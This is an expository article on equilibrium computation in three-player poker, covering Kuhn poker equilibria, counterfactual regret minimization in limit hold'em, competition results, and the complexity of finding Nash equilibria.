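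Bob follows an equilibrium in which Cat bluffs with the 1 and never with the 2. In that equilibrium he can occasionally call her bet with the 2 without harm, because the 2 beats her bluffs, and he does so one time in eight. But Cat follows an equilibrium in which she bluffs with the 2 and never with the 1. When Bob has the 2, Cat can't have it, so she bets only with the 4 and every call he makes loses.

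In two of the 24 deals, Bob has the 2, Cat has the 4 and Ann folds. Calling an eighth of the time in each costs Bob an extra quarter of a chip over the 24 deals. His loss grows from k/2 to 3k/4 a hand, or from 20.8 to 31.3 chips per thousand hands, and Cat gets the difference. Ann's strategy is the same throughout the family, so it fits both equilibria, and she still loses k/2. As in the Battle of the Sexes, the problem is that players have chosen strategies from different equilibria, though here they are competing for chips rather than trying to meet.

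Szafron and colleagues then look for the most robust strategies, those with the best worst-case payoff if every player follows some strategy from the family. Ann has no choice. Bob should bluff equally often with the 1 and the 2, which rules out the losing call and guarantees him −k/2. Cat should never bluff with the 1, which guarantees her k.

The guarantee depends heavily on everyone staying in the family. Ann never bets first in any of these equilibria, but only because Bob and Cat would call often enough to make betting pointless. Their probabilities of calling her opening bet with the 3 must add up to at least 1/2. In some of the robust equilibria Cat does all of this calling, and in others Bob does. If each follows an equilibrium that leaves it to the other, they call only with the 4.

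If Ann played a strategy from the family, she would never notice, because she would never open. But if she bet every 1 and every 2, she would win about 146 chips per thousand hands from the worst seat at the table instead of losing about 21, even though Bob and Cat would both be playing strategies that the recipe approves.

### What happens in repeated play

John Billingham studied smaller and larger versions of the game with starting pots of different sizes. *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (Billingham, 2017) first restricts the game so that only Cat may bet. In this version too, one player can move profit between the other two for some pot sizes. Billingham points out that two players who repeatedly face a third could use this to form an alliance. With a pot of five chips, though, if the second and third players team up, the first can retaliate by calling with the 3, which takes money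 from the third at no cost to herself.

A further simplification leaves each player one decision: how often Cat bluffs with the 1, how often Ann calls with the 3, and how often Bob calls with the 2. If the pot is more than about 6.77 times the bet, there are three equilibria. In one, Ann does the extra calling needed to catch Cat's bluffs; in another, Bob does; and in the third, they share it. Each would rather the other did it. With a pot of 9, for example, Ann loses 0.058 a hand from the betting if Bob does the extra calling and 0.065 if she does.

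Once the pot is larger than 7, the kind of worst-case reasoning that Szafron and colleagues recommend no longer works for choosing among the three equilibria, because it leads the players to different ones. Ann gets her best worst-case result from the equilibrium in which Bob calls, and Bob gets his from the one in which Ann calls. If both choose this way, neither calls, and Cat could more than double her profit, from 0.117 to 0.25 a hand, by bluffing every time she has the 1.

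Billingham modelled players who each steadily changed their own probability of bluffing or calling in whichever direction increased their profit, and they never settled on an equilibrium. Cat bluffs more, so her opponent calls more, so she bluffs less, so the opponent calls less, and so on. For large pots, the starting probabilities determine whether Ann or Bob ends up calling. In a more realistic version, players estimated each other's habits from between 6 and 192 recent hands. Those who adjusted slowly stayed near an equilibrium, while those who adjusted faster swung widely and let Cat earn slightly more.

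Billingham (2017), in *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker*, let all three players bet again, but made anyone with the 1 check or fold. Three equilibria coexist in three separate ranges of pot size. In the model of repeated play, the players' probabilities cycled or wandered erratically, and never settled from any starting point he tried. But each player's winnings stayed close to those of one of the equilibria, so the equilibria predicted the players' winnings much better than their moves. The model assumes that all players know each other's probabilities exactly and that nobody forms an alliance.

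Szafron and colleagues left open whether the original game has equilibria outside their family. Billingham (2018), in *Equilibrium solutions of three player Kuhn poker with N>3 cards*, solved the game numerically and got results consistent with theirs. With four cards, the starting pot of three chips is one of only four pot sizes at which the equilibrium payoffs can vary over a range, so Bob's ability to change Ann's payoff depends a good deal on the size of the ante.

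Larger decks bring more equilibria, with up to 24 coexisting at some pot sizes in the nine-card game. As the deck grows to 26 cards, the equilibria still form a complicated pattern, but their payoffs move closer together. This is mildly encouraging for real poker, where it would mean that choosing the wrong equilibrium loses little, but these games have only one round of betting and one bet size. Billingham followed only one connected curve of equilibria in each game, so there may be more equilibria.

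### An equilibrium program against ten rivals

None of this shows how an equilibrium strategy does against opponents who aren't following one. Ganzfried and colleagues tested this in 2018 with three-player Kuhn poker. The opponents were ten programs that students wrote for a class project, using neural networks, counterfactual regret minimization, opponent modeling or hand-written rules. The researchers left out an eleventh program that ran very slowly and played poorly.

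Their own program followed one of the robust equilibria, the one in which the second player never bluffs, and didn't learn during play. They also tried the other end of the robust range, in which the second player bluffs a quarter of the time. That strategy isn't quite an equilibrium, because it has Bob always call an opening bet with the 3, and the formulas of Szafron and colleagues allow him to call at most 15 times in 16. Against two copies of it, Ann could gain about five chips per thousand hands by opening with the 4.

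Every combination of three programs played ten matches of 3,000 hands in each of the six possible seating orders. The matches were duplicated, which means that each seat got the same cards whichever program was sitting in it, so that good cards could not decide the ranking. The totals, in hundreds of thousands of chips, were:

| Program | Total |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium program | 2.81 |
| Best student program | 2.54 |
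| Next five student programs | 2.32, 2.25, 1.74, 1.42, 1.18 |
| Last four student programs | −1.34, −1.65, −3.48, −9.56 |

Each program played about 8.1 million hands. The equilibrium program won roughly 35 chips per thousand hands, and its closest rival won roughly 31. Both versions of the equilibrium program scored 2.81.

This is good evidence that an equilibrium strategy can win a three-player contest even though theory doesn't guarantee it. The strategy came first without studying its opponents, several of which were designed to adapt. The opponents had no reason to play strategies from the family of equilibria, so the strategy did well even where the argument for its robustness doesn't apply.

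This result may not generalize. Most of the winnings came from weak players, with the worst program alone accounting for about 60% of the four losing programs' total losses. A ranking by total winnings therefore mainly measures who wins the most from weak players, and the opponents were class projects, not professionals. Ganzfried and colleagues chose their equilibrium from the robust range, so the test doesn't show how an arbitrary equilibrium would have done. Also, no two opponents set out to work together against the program. Ganzfried and colleagues say they can't tell whether the result would hold in other games.

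The game is zero-sum, so the eleven totals should add up to zero, but they add up to −1.77. This discrepancy is more than six times the winner's lead of 0.27, and the paper does not explain it.

### Adding a program that studies its opponents

Ganzfried, Wang and Chiswick (2022) ran a larger contest in *Opponent Modeling in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. It again had ten class programs, plus three equilibrium programs (from the two ends and the middle of the robust range) and a new program that models its opponents.

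Before play, the new program draws ten possible strategies for each opponent in each seat, scattered around an equilibrium. After every hand, it gives more weight to the strategies more likely to produce the bets it saw, taking into account that folded cards stay hidden. It plays an equilibrium strategy for the first 100 hands, then a best response to the weighted average. In a second run, the researchers changed its starting assumption to opponents who choose their actions at random.

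| Program | Chips per 1,000 hands | With the random starting assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent modeller | 48 | −54 |
| Equilibrium, second player never bluffs | 37 | 47 |
| Equilibrium, middle of the range | 35 | 44 |
| Equilibrium, second player bluffs most | 30 | 40 |
| Best two student programs | 34 and 33 | 42 and 46 |

The modeller beat every equilibrium program by a wide margin, with standard errors of 0.4 to 0.6 chips. Changing its starting assumption dropped it to second-to-last place, so its success also depended on using equilibrium strategies as a sensible first guess about how unknown opponents play. Starting with 100 hands of equilibrium play mattered much less, since any number from 0 to 200 gave similar results.

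The choice of equilibrium made a bigger difference than it had in 2018. The strategy in which the second player bluffs most finished seven chips per thousand hands behind the one in which that player never bluffs, and two student programs beat it in both runs. In 2018 the same two strategies had tied, but they played only against student programs, not against the modeller or each other.

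## Three-player limit hold'em: a two-player algorithm used without its guarantee

Szafron and colleagues used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) to find equilibria in three-player Kuhn poker. Their research group at the University of Alberta also ran it on three-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 5 × 10¹⁷ decisions. The proof that CFR finds an equilibrium covers only two players. The resulting programs still won competitions, and Pluribus later beat professionals with a version of the same algorithm.

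### How CFR learns at one decision

*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced CFR as a way to find equilibria in two-player poker. One program repeatedly plays every seat and, in each round of training, updates its strategy at the decisions a player can face. A decision is defined by what the player knows at that moment, so situations that differ only in the other players' cards count as one.

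An action's **regret** is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action at that decision, instead of using her current mixture of actions, if the other players' strategies stayed the same. The program adds up each action's regrets over all rounds so far. In the next round, it takes each action that has a positive total with probability proportional to that total, and never takes the others. If no total is positive, it picks evenly at random. This rule is called **regret matching**.

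Suppose Ann has one chip in the pot and can fold, call or raise. Folding always costs her that chip, but the values of calling and raising depend on how Bob and Cat are currently playing.

| | Fold | Call | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1: probability** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Value in chips | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Regret | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Round 2: probability** | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Value in chips | −1 | 2 | −1 |
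| Regret | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total regret so far | −4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Round 3: probability** | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In round 1, Ann averages 2 chips. Always raising would have averaged 4 and always calling 3, so her regret is 2 for raising and 1 for calling. She raises more in round 2, but Bob and Cat have also changed their strategies, and raising now loses a chip. Her average falls to 0, her regret for calling grows, and in round 3 she mostly calls.

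The full algorithm also multiplies each regret by the probability that the cards and the other players' actions lead to this decision. This probability ignores Ann's own earlier actions, as if she had done everything she could to get there, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". Ignoring them lets the program keep learning about decisions that Ann's current strategy avoids.

Zinkevich and his co-authors proved that a player's regret for the whole game, measured against the best single strategy in hindsight, is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at all her decisions. The program can therefore work on each decision separately. They also proved an upper limit on the average regret per round that is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as much training halves the limit. They used this method to find an approximate equilibrium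 for a simplified two-player hold'em with about 10¹² states, a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle.

The final strategy is the average of Ann's strategies over all the rounds. At each decision, a round counts for more if Ann's own strategy in that round was more likely to get her there. The averaging matters because the strategies of individual rounds can keep changing forever, as when two Rock-Paper-Scissors players chase each other from Rock to Paper to Scissors. Their average strategies can still be an even mix.

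### Why low regret is enough for two players

Suppose Ann and Bob have trained for many rounds, and each has an average regret of at most epsilon per round. Ann has won w per round on average, so Bob has won −w.

Since Ann's regret is low, no single strategy would have earned her more than w plus epsilon against the series of strategies Bob used. Playing against the whole series gives the same average result as playing against Bob's average strategy, so the same limit applies against that strategy too. By the same reasoning, no strategy earns Bob more than −w plus epsilon against Ann's average strategy. Ann wins what Bob loses, so her average strategy guarantees her at least w minus epsilon.

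If both play their average strategies, Ann gets at least w minus epsilon, and no other strategy would get her more than w plus epsilon. Neither player can gain more than twice epsilon by switching. The two averages are therefore an approximate equilibrium, which gets closer to an exact one as training continues.

### What is left with three players

With Cat in the game, low regret still means that no player could have gained much by using one fixed strategy throughout the training. But that gain is measured against what the other two players did together in each round. If Bob and Cat tended to bluff in the same rounds, their average strategies, played independently, would not reproduce that pattern. The last step of the proof also fails, because limiting Bob's winnings no longer limits Ann's losses.

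The training rounds do approach a **coarse correlated equilibrium**, a joint distribution over all players' play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. To play this equilibrium, the players would need a shared signal to determine which training round they all copy. A program in a competition has no such signal, so it takes one player's average strategy from the joint distribution and plays it against opponents it did not train with.

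MacQueen and Wright, in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give a small example of how this can go wrong. In the Battle of the Sexes, the wife gets 1 and the husband 0 if they meet at the opera, and the reverse if they meet at the football. If they miss each other, both lose 1. Suppose they meet at the opera in half the training rounds and at the football in the other half. Each averages 1/2, and neither has any regret, since the wife would have averaged 0 by always going to the opera and −1/2 by always going to the football.

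Each spouse's average strategy, taken separately, is a coin toss. If both toss coins, they miss each other half the time and average −1/4. The wife would do better by always going to the opera, so the two strategies are not an equilibrium. Adding a dummy player who pays the couple's winnings and collects their losses turns this into a three-player zero-sum game with the same problem.

### How close CFR comes in small poker games

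The example shows that CFR's average strategies can be far from an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that this happens in poker. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*, tested CFR on two small games. They trained for 100 million rounds, then calculated how much each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other two kept their strategies.

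Three-player Kuhn poker came out well. The largest gain was 0.0045 antes per hand, for the player who acts last. (Abou Risk and Szafron give epsilon as 0.0017, which is the average over the three seats.)

Their other game was three-player Leduc hold'em, which is closer to real poker. The deck has eight cards, two each of four ranks. Each player gets one private card, and a public card appears between the two rounds of betting. Players can raise, a pair beats any single card, and two players with equal hands split the pot. The three players could gain 0.119, 0.130 and 0.111 antes per hand by deviating alone, so epsilon was 0.130. That is large in a game where the best seat earns about 0.44. Abou Risk and Szafron concluded that their hope of using CFR to find equilibria in more complex games had failed.

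Thirteen years later, MacQueen and Wright repeated the Leduc test and found a much smaller epsilon. They ran CFR 30 times from different random starting points, for only 10,000 rounds each, and epsilon was never more than 0.017. With a faster variant called CFR+, it was at most 0.013 after 1,000 rounds. Neither paper explains the difference. The method of measurement is unlikely to be the reason, because Abou Risk and Szafron used CFR itself to search for the best responses, and an imperfect search could only have made their epsilon too low.

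CFR probably comes close to an equilibrium in three-player Leduc hold'em, since thirty runs agree, which is better evidence than a single run. No theorem explains why, though MacQueen and Wright connect this result to how closely the game resembles a set of two-player games.

### Making hold'em small enough

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five public cards appear in three stages. There are four rounds of betting, one before the first public cards and one after each stage. The best five-card hand wins. Two players make forced bets before the hand starts, the **small blind** and the **big blind**, which is twice as large. In limit hold'em the size of every bet is fixed, and each betting round allows at most four bets.

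A third player makes limit hold'em more than a million times larger. Abou Risk (2009), in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create a Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agent*, puts the three-player game at about 10²⁴ states, compared with 10¹⁸ for two players. To make the game small enough for CFR, Abou Risk and Szafron sorted hands into **buckets** and had the program play every hand in a bucket the same way. They ranked hands by the expected square of their chance of beating a random hand. Squaring favours hands that may become very strong, such as four cards of one suit, over hands that will stay mediocre.

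They built two kinds of program of roughly the same size. One had only two buckets in each betting round, so it could only distinguish above-average hands from below-average ones, but it remembered its buckets from earlier rounds. To fit it into 32 gigabytes of memory, they also limited the last betting round to three bets. The other had sixteen buckets in each round but forgot the earlier ones. This breaks another condition of the CFR proof, which assumes that players remember everything they have seen. The longer of the two sixteen-bucket runs took about a month for 43 million training rounds.

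The researchers could not calculate how far these strategies were from an equilibrium, because that would have taken another run of CFR for each seat, and each run takes months. Even if they had known the distance, they could not have used it to predict how the programs would do against arbitrary opponents, so they had the programs play millions of hands.

### Losing to programs that ignore their cards

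Abou Risk and Szafron measured winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. On that scale, a player who folds every hand loses 500, because over three hands she pays one big blind and one small blind.

The first tournament had seven programs. CFR produced three of them, the two-bucket program and two versions of the sixteen-bucket program, one trained for longer than the other. The fourth was Poki, an older Alberta program that models its opponents. The other three ignored their cards. One always called, one always raised, and one called or raised with equal probability.

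The two-bucket program won the most, 530, mainly because it won so much from the players who ignored their cards. The sixteen-bucket programs won 341 and 333, and Poki won 327. When the researchers repeatedly dropped the program with the worst results until three remained, the sixteen-bucket programs won 50 and 48, and the two-bucket program lost 98.

The sixteen-bucket programs had little protection against heavy losses. In one match, against a program that always raised and another that raised half the time, they lost 636 and 725 per hand, more than they would have lost by folding every hand. Neither opponent used its cards to choose its actions, and the two were not working together. Abou Risk describes how a player can be "squeezed" between two others who keep raising, and so lose control over the size of the pot. In a two-player game, a player can always stop the raising by calling.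 The two-bucket program, which distinguished between hands much more crudely, won 734 per hand against the same pair.

### Two-player experts for hands where someone has folded

In more than half of the hands these programs played against copies of themselves (about 70% for the sixteen-bucket versions), one player folded before the first public cards appeared. Only two players then remain, and whatever one wins, the other loses, so the CFR guarantee applies again. This part of the game is also much smaller, so the program can use more buckets.

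Abou Risk and Szafron built separate strategies, called **heads-up experts**, for the six most common ways in which one player folds and leaves two. Computing a two-player solution requires an assumption about which cards the players are likely to have, and that depends on the bets they have already made. The researchers first tried assuming that the players could have any hand. They also tried assuming that the players raised with their strongest hands and folded their weakest, based on professionals' advice and strong programs.

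They then ran a second tournament without the programs that ignore their cards:

| Program | No experts | Experts, any hand | Experts, hands that fit the bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buckets | −47 | −21 | 8 |
| Sixteen buckets | 57 | 26 | 49 |

Poki came last with −72. The experts helped the two-bucket program and made the sixteen-bucket program slightly worse, although the experts have a theoretical guarantee and the program they replaced does not. That guarantee only covers a game in which both players reach the point where the expert takes over with the assumed cards, so an expert built on a wrong assumption has solved a different game. Abou Risk and Szafron expected better results from experts whose starting assumptions came from the three-player strategy, but did not have time to try it.

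### The competition results

The Annual Computer Poker Competition added an event for more than two players in 2008, with six at a table. Only six programs entered, and the winner, Poki, had been designed in 1999. Abou Risk took this as evidence of little or no progress in multiplayer poker. The organizers reduced the table to three players for 2009, partly to attract new research.

Seven programs from five teams entered the 2009 event. The sixteen-bucket program came first, winning an average of 319 per hand against pairs of programs from other teams, and the version with heads-up experts came second with 299. They placed first and second both when programs were ranked by total winnings and when they were ranked by repeatedly eliminating the weakest.

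CFR programs also won the elimination event in each of the next three years. Gibson and Szafron report in *Regret Minimization in Multiplayer Extensive Games* that their 2010 entries, which used experts for parts of the game, won the three-player events by a significant margin. Gibson (2013) describes the 2012 winner in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. It used very fine buckets for the 0.023% of betting sequences that came up often or involved large pots, and coarse buckets for the rest.

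Five programs entered the 2012 elimination event. These are their winnings in each stage, in thousandths of a big blind per hand:

| Program | All five | Without the weakest | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean3p (Gibson) | 37 | 28 | 23 |
| little.rock | 13 | −4 | −9 |
| neo.poker.lab | 7 | −11 | −14 |
| sartre | 5 | −12 | |
| dcubot | −62 | | |

The 2009 win was large, but the opponents were probably weak. In an average match, the two opponents lost about 160 each, nearly a third of what they would have lost by folding every hand. The 2012 result is more convincing, even though there were only four opponents. Gibson's lead over the runner-up grew from 24 to 32 when the weakest program dropped out, so the lead did not depend on winning more from that program than others did.

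Only a handful of programs competed in each year, a small sample of the ways to play poker. No humans played, so the results don't show how CFR would do against human experts. The 2009 organizers excluded matches with two programs from the same team, which is reasonable in a competition but removes the opponents most likely to work together. Alberta's entries also differed from the others in many ways, including the size of their strategies, so the wins don't show how much CFR contributed.

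Gibson also had the winners of the four elimination events from 2009 to 2012 play one another. Their average winnings were −26, −10, 11 and 24, in order of year. This suggests that finer buckets and better use of memory made the programs stronger, but all four used CFR, so these matches can't show whether another method would have beaten them.

### What Gibson proved

Gibson wanted to explain why CFR works with three players. Coarse correlated equilibrium doesn't explain much, because it is weak enough to allow obviously bad play.

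A strategy is **strictly dominated** if some other strategy earns more whatever the other players do. Once everyone discards such strategies, more may become dominated, and any strategy that this process removes is **iteratively strictly dominated**. Gibson similarly defined an action as strictly dominated if some plan does better from that decision onward than every plan that takes the action, against any play by the other players that can lead to that decision.

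In two-player Kuhn poker, which has three cards, calling a bet with the lowest card and folding the highest are strictly dominated actions. Once neither player does either, betting first with the middle card is dominated too, because the opponent will call with the highest card and fold the lowest.

Gibson proved three results, for any number of players:

- **Regret matching in games with a single simultaneous choice.** If an iteratively strictly dominated strategy involves no chance, the program stops playing it after a finite number of rounds. If the strategy is a mixture, then after some point the program's current strategy always lacks at least one of its ingredients.
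- **CFR and dominated actions.** The share of training rounds in which CFR gives an iteratively strictly dominated action any probability tends to zero. In the average strategy, the probability that the player's own choices lead to that decision and then to that action also tends to zero.
- **CFR and dominated strategies.** The share of rounds in which CFR's current strategy includes all the ingredients of an iteratively strictly dominated strategy tends to zero.

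For both results about CFR, it must become rare for a round to include a decision where no action has positive total regret. Gibson couldn't prove that this always happens, but he found that such decisions came up less and less often when he trained on simplified hold'em. The result about actions also requires the other players to keep reaching the relevant decisions, with at least some fixed probability in at least some fixed share of the rounds. Otherwise, the program stops learning there and may keep a bad action.

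The result about strategies does not cover the average strategy, which all the winners from 2009 to 2012 played. Gibson gives a game in which the average is itself dominated. In a similar game, Ann and Bob each get 4 if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Ann can also choose C and get 3 for certain. If they alternate in training between both choosing A and both choosing B, Ann gets 4 every time and has no regret. Her average strategy is to toss a coin between A and B, which earns 2 on average whatever Bob does, so C dominates it.

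Other papers state the result more broadly. Gibson and Szafron's earlier summary requires only that opponents keep reaching a decision with positive probability. MacQueen and Wright, citing Gibson's later thesis, write that algorithms whose regret vanishes play strictly dominated strategies with vanishing probability. Low regret alone does not ensure this. In one of Gibson's examples, Ann has an option that always earns 1 less than another, yet she can choose it a quarter of the time without regret because her other choices match her opponent's play well enough. His proof relies on how regret matching drops actions with low regret totals.

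### How little this excludes in hold'em

Avoiding dominated play can be enough to do well in a very small game. Gibson ran a tournament of two-player Kuhn poker with six strategies, one of which avoided iteratively dominated actions and otherwise chose at random. That strategy broke even against all three equilibrium strategies and had the highest total winnings.

Ruling out obvious errors leaves much more undecided with three players. In three-player Kuhn poker, the obvious decisions settled fewer than half of the probabilities, so Bob could still move money from Ann to Cat. Gibson writes that three-player hold'em is too complex to analyze for domination beyond obvious errors such as folding the best hand. His theorems also apply only to the simplified game on which the program trains, and his buckets discard information from earlier rounds, which breaks one of the assumptions. He leaves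 open how much of CFR's success in hold'em the theory explains.

The theory led to a practical improvement. Since the average strategy has no guarantee with three players, Gibson suggested discarding it and playing the strategy from the latest round of training. This halves the memory needed, because the program no longer stores a running average. He tested this by retraining the 2012 winner in the same simplified game and playing both versions against the three earlier champions. The average strategy needed 20 days of training to win 0.025 big blinds per hand, and the latest strategy won more after 5 days. Gibson says it is unclear whether the latest strategy improved faster because it dropped dominated play sooner.

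## Programs that compute three-player equilibria exactly or nearly so

CFR has no guarantee of reaching an equilibrium with three players, although it comes close in some small games. Other programs search for an equilibrium by different means and then measure how near they are. Checking a strategy profile is much easier than finding a good one, because computing epsilon, the most any player could gain by changing strategy alone, takes only one best response per player. According to *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026), this requires one pass through the game tree per player, roughly the work of one more round of training.

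### Why finding an equilibrium is hard

Linear programming finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in time that grows only as a fixed power of the game's size. Nobody has a method that fast for games in general, and complexity theorists have good reason to doubt that one exists.

NP-complete, the usual label for hard problems, doesn't fit the task of finding a Nash equilibrium, because it applies to yes-or-no questions. As *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out, the answer to "does this game have a Nash equilibrium?" is always yes. Papadimitriou therefore defined a class called **PPAD**, for search problems in which a particular kind of argument proves that a solution exists without showing where it is.

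The model problem is a network of one-way streets with far too many junctions to list. Each junction has at most one street leading in and one leading out, so the network consists of separate routes and loops. A short program gives the neighbours of any junction you name. You know one junction where a route begins. That route must end somewhere, and the task is to find an end. Following the route would reach one, but it might pass through more junctions than any computer could visit.

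A problem is **PPAD-complete** if it belongs to this class and a fast method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class quickly. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recounts how Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium of a four-player game is PPAD-complete, even allowing a tiny epsilon. Other researchers soon extended the result to three players, and then Chen and Deng to two. Their proof turns any street network into a game whose equilibrium probabilities carry out the network program's calculations, so anyone who found an equilibrium could use it to find the end of a route. Adding a dummy player turns a two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game, so three-player zero-sum games are just as hard.

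Theorists allow an error of epsilon partly because a computer cannot always write down an exact equilibrium. In Nash's three-player poker example, the equilibrium probabilities involve the square root of 321, which is irrational. The problem of computing an exact three-player equilibrium is complete for a broader complexity class called FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts.

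A larger epsilon doesn't make the problem easy either. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some fixed epsilon, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions per player can take about n to the power log n steps, or something like 10³⁰ for a thousand actions. The proof assumes that the street problem takes exponential time, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The best known method takes about the same number of steps. It tries every short list of actions, because some approximate equilibrium always mixes evenly over such a list. Rubinstein also proved that with n players, any method must look up a number of payoffs that grows exponentially with n.

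These theorems are about the hardest games of each size. Under their assumptions, no method is fast on every game, but they don't establish whether a particular game, such as three-player Kuhn poker, is hard. The most widely used algorithm for linear programming also takes exponential time on specially built examples, yet it works well in practice. Researchers explained this by showing that a little random noise removes the bad examples. The same explanation doesn't work for equilibria, because *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that the problem stays PPAD-complete even with substantial random noise in the payoffs. The hardness therefore doesn't depend on exact payoffs, but the theorem still assumes that an adversary chooses the game before the noise is added. To learn whether a given poker game is hard, one has to try solving it.

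### Poker tournaments with three players left

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2008), in *Computing an Approximate Jam/Fold Equilibrium for 3-player No-Limit Texas Hold'em Tournaments*, computed an approximate equilibrium for the end of a small online tournament, when three players remain. Suppose ten people pay $10 each, and the last three win $50, $30 and $20. Chips have no cash value, but a player who runs out of them is eliminated.

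This makes three-player endings different from ordinary poker. Suppose Ann has 4,900 chips, Bob has 5,000 and Cat has 100. Bob bets everything, and Ann has an even chance of winning if she calls. On average, she would have the same number of chips whether she calls or folds, but calling lowers her expected prize. If she folds, Cat will probably go out soon, and Ann can expect about $40, halfway between first and second prize. If she calls, she ends up with first or third prize, which averages $35.

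Ganzfried and Sandholm studied an endgame in which the three players have 13,500 chips between them and the forced bets are 300 and 600. They allowed players only to go all in ("jam") or fold, before any public cards appear, because the players have so few chips relative to the forced bets. Earlier work on two-player endings had found that this restriction cost a player at most 1.4% of the prize. Stacks come in multiples of 300, so there are 946 ways to divide the chips. For each division, the three players face 1,014 decisions between them, one for each type of starting hand and each sequence of actions before their turn, which makes nearly a million decisions in all.

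The program has two loops. The inner loop solves a single hand by fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the others' average strategies so far. With three players these averages may never settle, but if they do, they form an equilibrium. Solving a hand also requires an estimate of how much money each division of chips that could follow it is worth to each player. The outer loop takes its first estimates from a poker players' rule of thumb, that a player's chance of winning the tournament equals their share of the chips. It solves all 946 hands using these values, replaces the values with the results, and repeats until they stop changing.

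The computation took 21 outer rounds of several hours each. Before that, 16 processors had spent a month computing the probability of every outcome when all three players go all in.

The prizes strongly affect the strategies. With equal stacks, the third player calls with only 2.1% of hands when the first two are all in. In a single hand played for cash with the same stacks, the third player calls with 19.7%.

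### Proving that the tournament strategies are close

Convergence doesn't prove that the program has found an equilibrium. *Computing Equilibria in Multiplayer Stochastic Games of Imperfect Information*, the 2009 follow-up, gives an example. Suppose the program starts by valuing every division of the chips at $100 for each player, which is more than the first prize. Folding then looks like everyone's best move, since it appears to be worth $100. The values don't change, so the program stops after one round with a strategy under which the tournament never ends and nobody wins a prize.

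Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore wrote a separate check. Once two players' strategies are fixed, the third faces a one-player problem with 2,838 situations, one for each seat and division of the chips. Starting from the strategy under test, the check solves a set of linear equations to find exactly how much that strategy earns from each situation. It then switches to better choices and repeats until nothing improves. This provably ends in a true best response.

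The check finished in two rounds and showed that, from any starting position, no player could gain more than 4.9 cents by deviating, which is less than 0.1% of the first prize. This bound covers only deviations to other all-in-or-fold strategies, and it relies on chip shares to value outcomes that leave two players. Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured that the strategies would also be close to an equilibrium of the full game, with all bet sizes, but could not prove it.

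An improved version of the method moves the check's linear equations into the outer loop, so if it converges, the result must be an equilibrium. It reached an epsilon of five cents in about a third of the time the old version took. The change mattered more in a four-player naval planning game. Ganzfried (2020), in *Computing Nash Equilibria in Multiplayer DAG-Structured Stochastic Games with Persistent Imperfect Information*, reports that every version of the old method failed to reach an equilibrium there and every version of the new one succeeded.

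Ganzfried also explains that tournaments were a convenient case because players get new cards for every hand. Their earlier play reveals nothing about their current cards, so a program can solve each hand separately. Within a full hand of hold'em, however, the same hidden cards matter through four rounds of betting.

### Writing an equilibrium as equations

Fictitious play may wander forever. The alternative is a **complete** method, which always finds an equilibrium if it runs for long enough.

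*Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2020) uses the fact that in an equilibrium, each action either has probability zero or earns as much as the player's best action. A yes-or-no variable for each action records which of the two holds. The solver looks for numbers that satisfy all the conditions at once, with nothing to maximize.

With two players, these conditions are linear apart from the yes-or-no variables. With three, Ann's payoff depends on the probability that Bob does one thing while Cat does another, which is a product of two unknowns. The commercial solver Gurobi had recently added a way to handle such products, called **spatial branch and bound**. Suppose two unknown probabilities can each range from 0 to 1. If both are 1/4, the solver's linear estimates only place their product between 0 and 1/4. Narrowing both ranges to 0 to 1/2 tightens the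 estimate to between 0 and 1/8. So the solver keeps splitting the ranges into smaller boxes and discards every box whose estimates rule out an equilibrium.

Ganzfried tested this on games with random payoffs between 0 and 1, giving each game up to 900 seconds. The table sets the results beside the average epsilon of CFR and fictitious play after 10,000 rounds on other random games of the same kind:

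| Players | Actions each | Exact method, average seconds | Out of time | CFR epsilon | Fictitious play epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.02 | 0% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.86 | 0% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.35 | 0% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 3 | 608 | 58% | 0.035 | 0.033 |

An epsilon of 0.02 is 2% of the payoff range, which is poor for such tiny games, so CFR's good record in small poker games doesn't carry over to games in general. But the exact method struggles with five players and three actions each, where it ran out of time more often than an older complete method (46%). *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Cerny, Das Gupta and Kroer, 2025) reduces this problem with a version that starts from a good approximate solution and, if stopped early, returns the best profile found so far and its epsilon.

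### Adding hidden cards

These methods need a table of payoffs, which is infeasible for poker. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player has 16 decisions with two options each, which makes 65,536 complete plans per player. The table would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ cells.

The **sequence form** avoids this by using one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, such as checking with the 3 and then calling a bet. The variable is the probability that the player makes all of those choices. A player in Kuhn poker has only 33 such variables, and payoffs are still linear in each player's own variables. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried 2025, published in *Games* in 2026) writes the equilibrium conditions in this form and gives them to the same solver.

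With obviously bad actions removed, such as calling with the lowest card, the solver found an equilibrium in 2.47 seconds. Without this step, it failed to solve the game in 24 hours.

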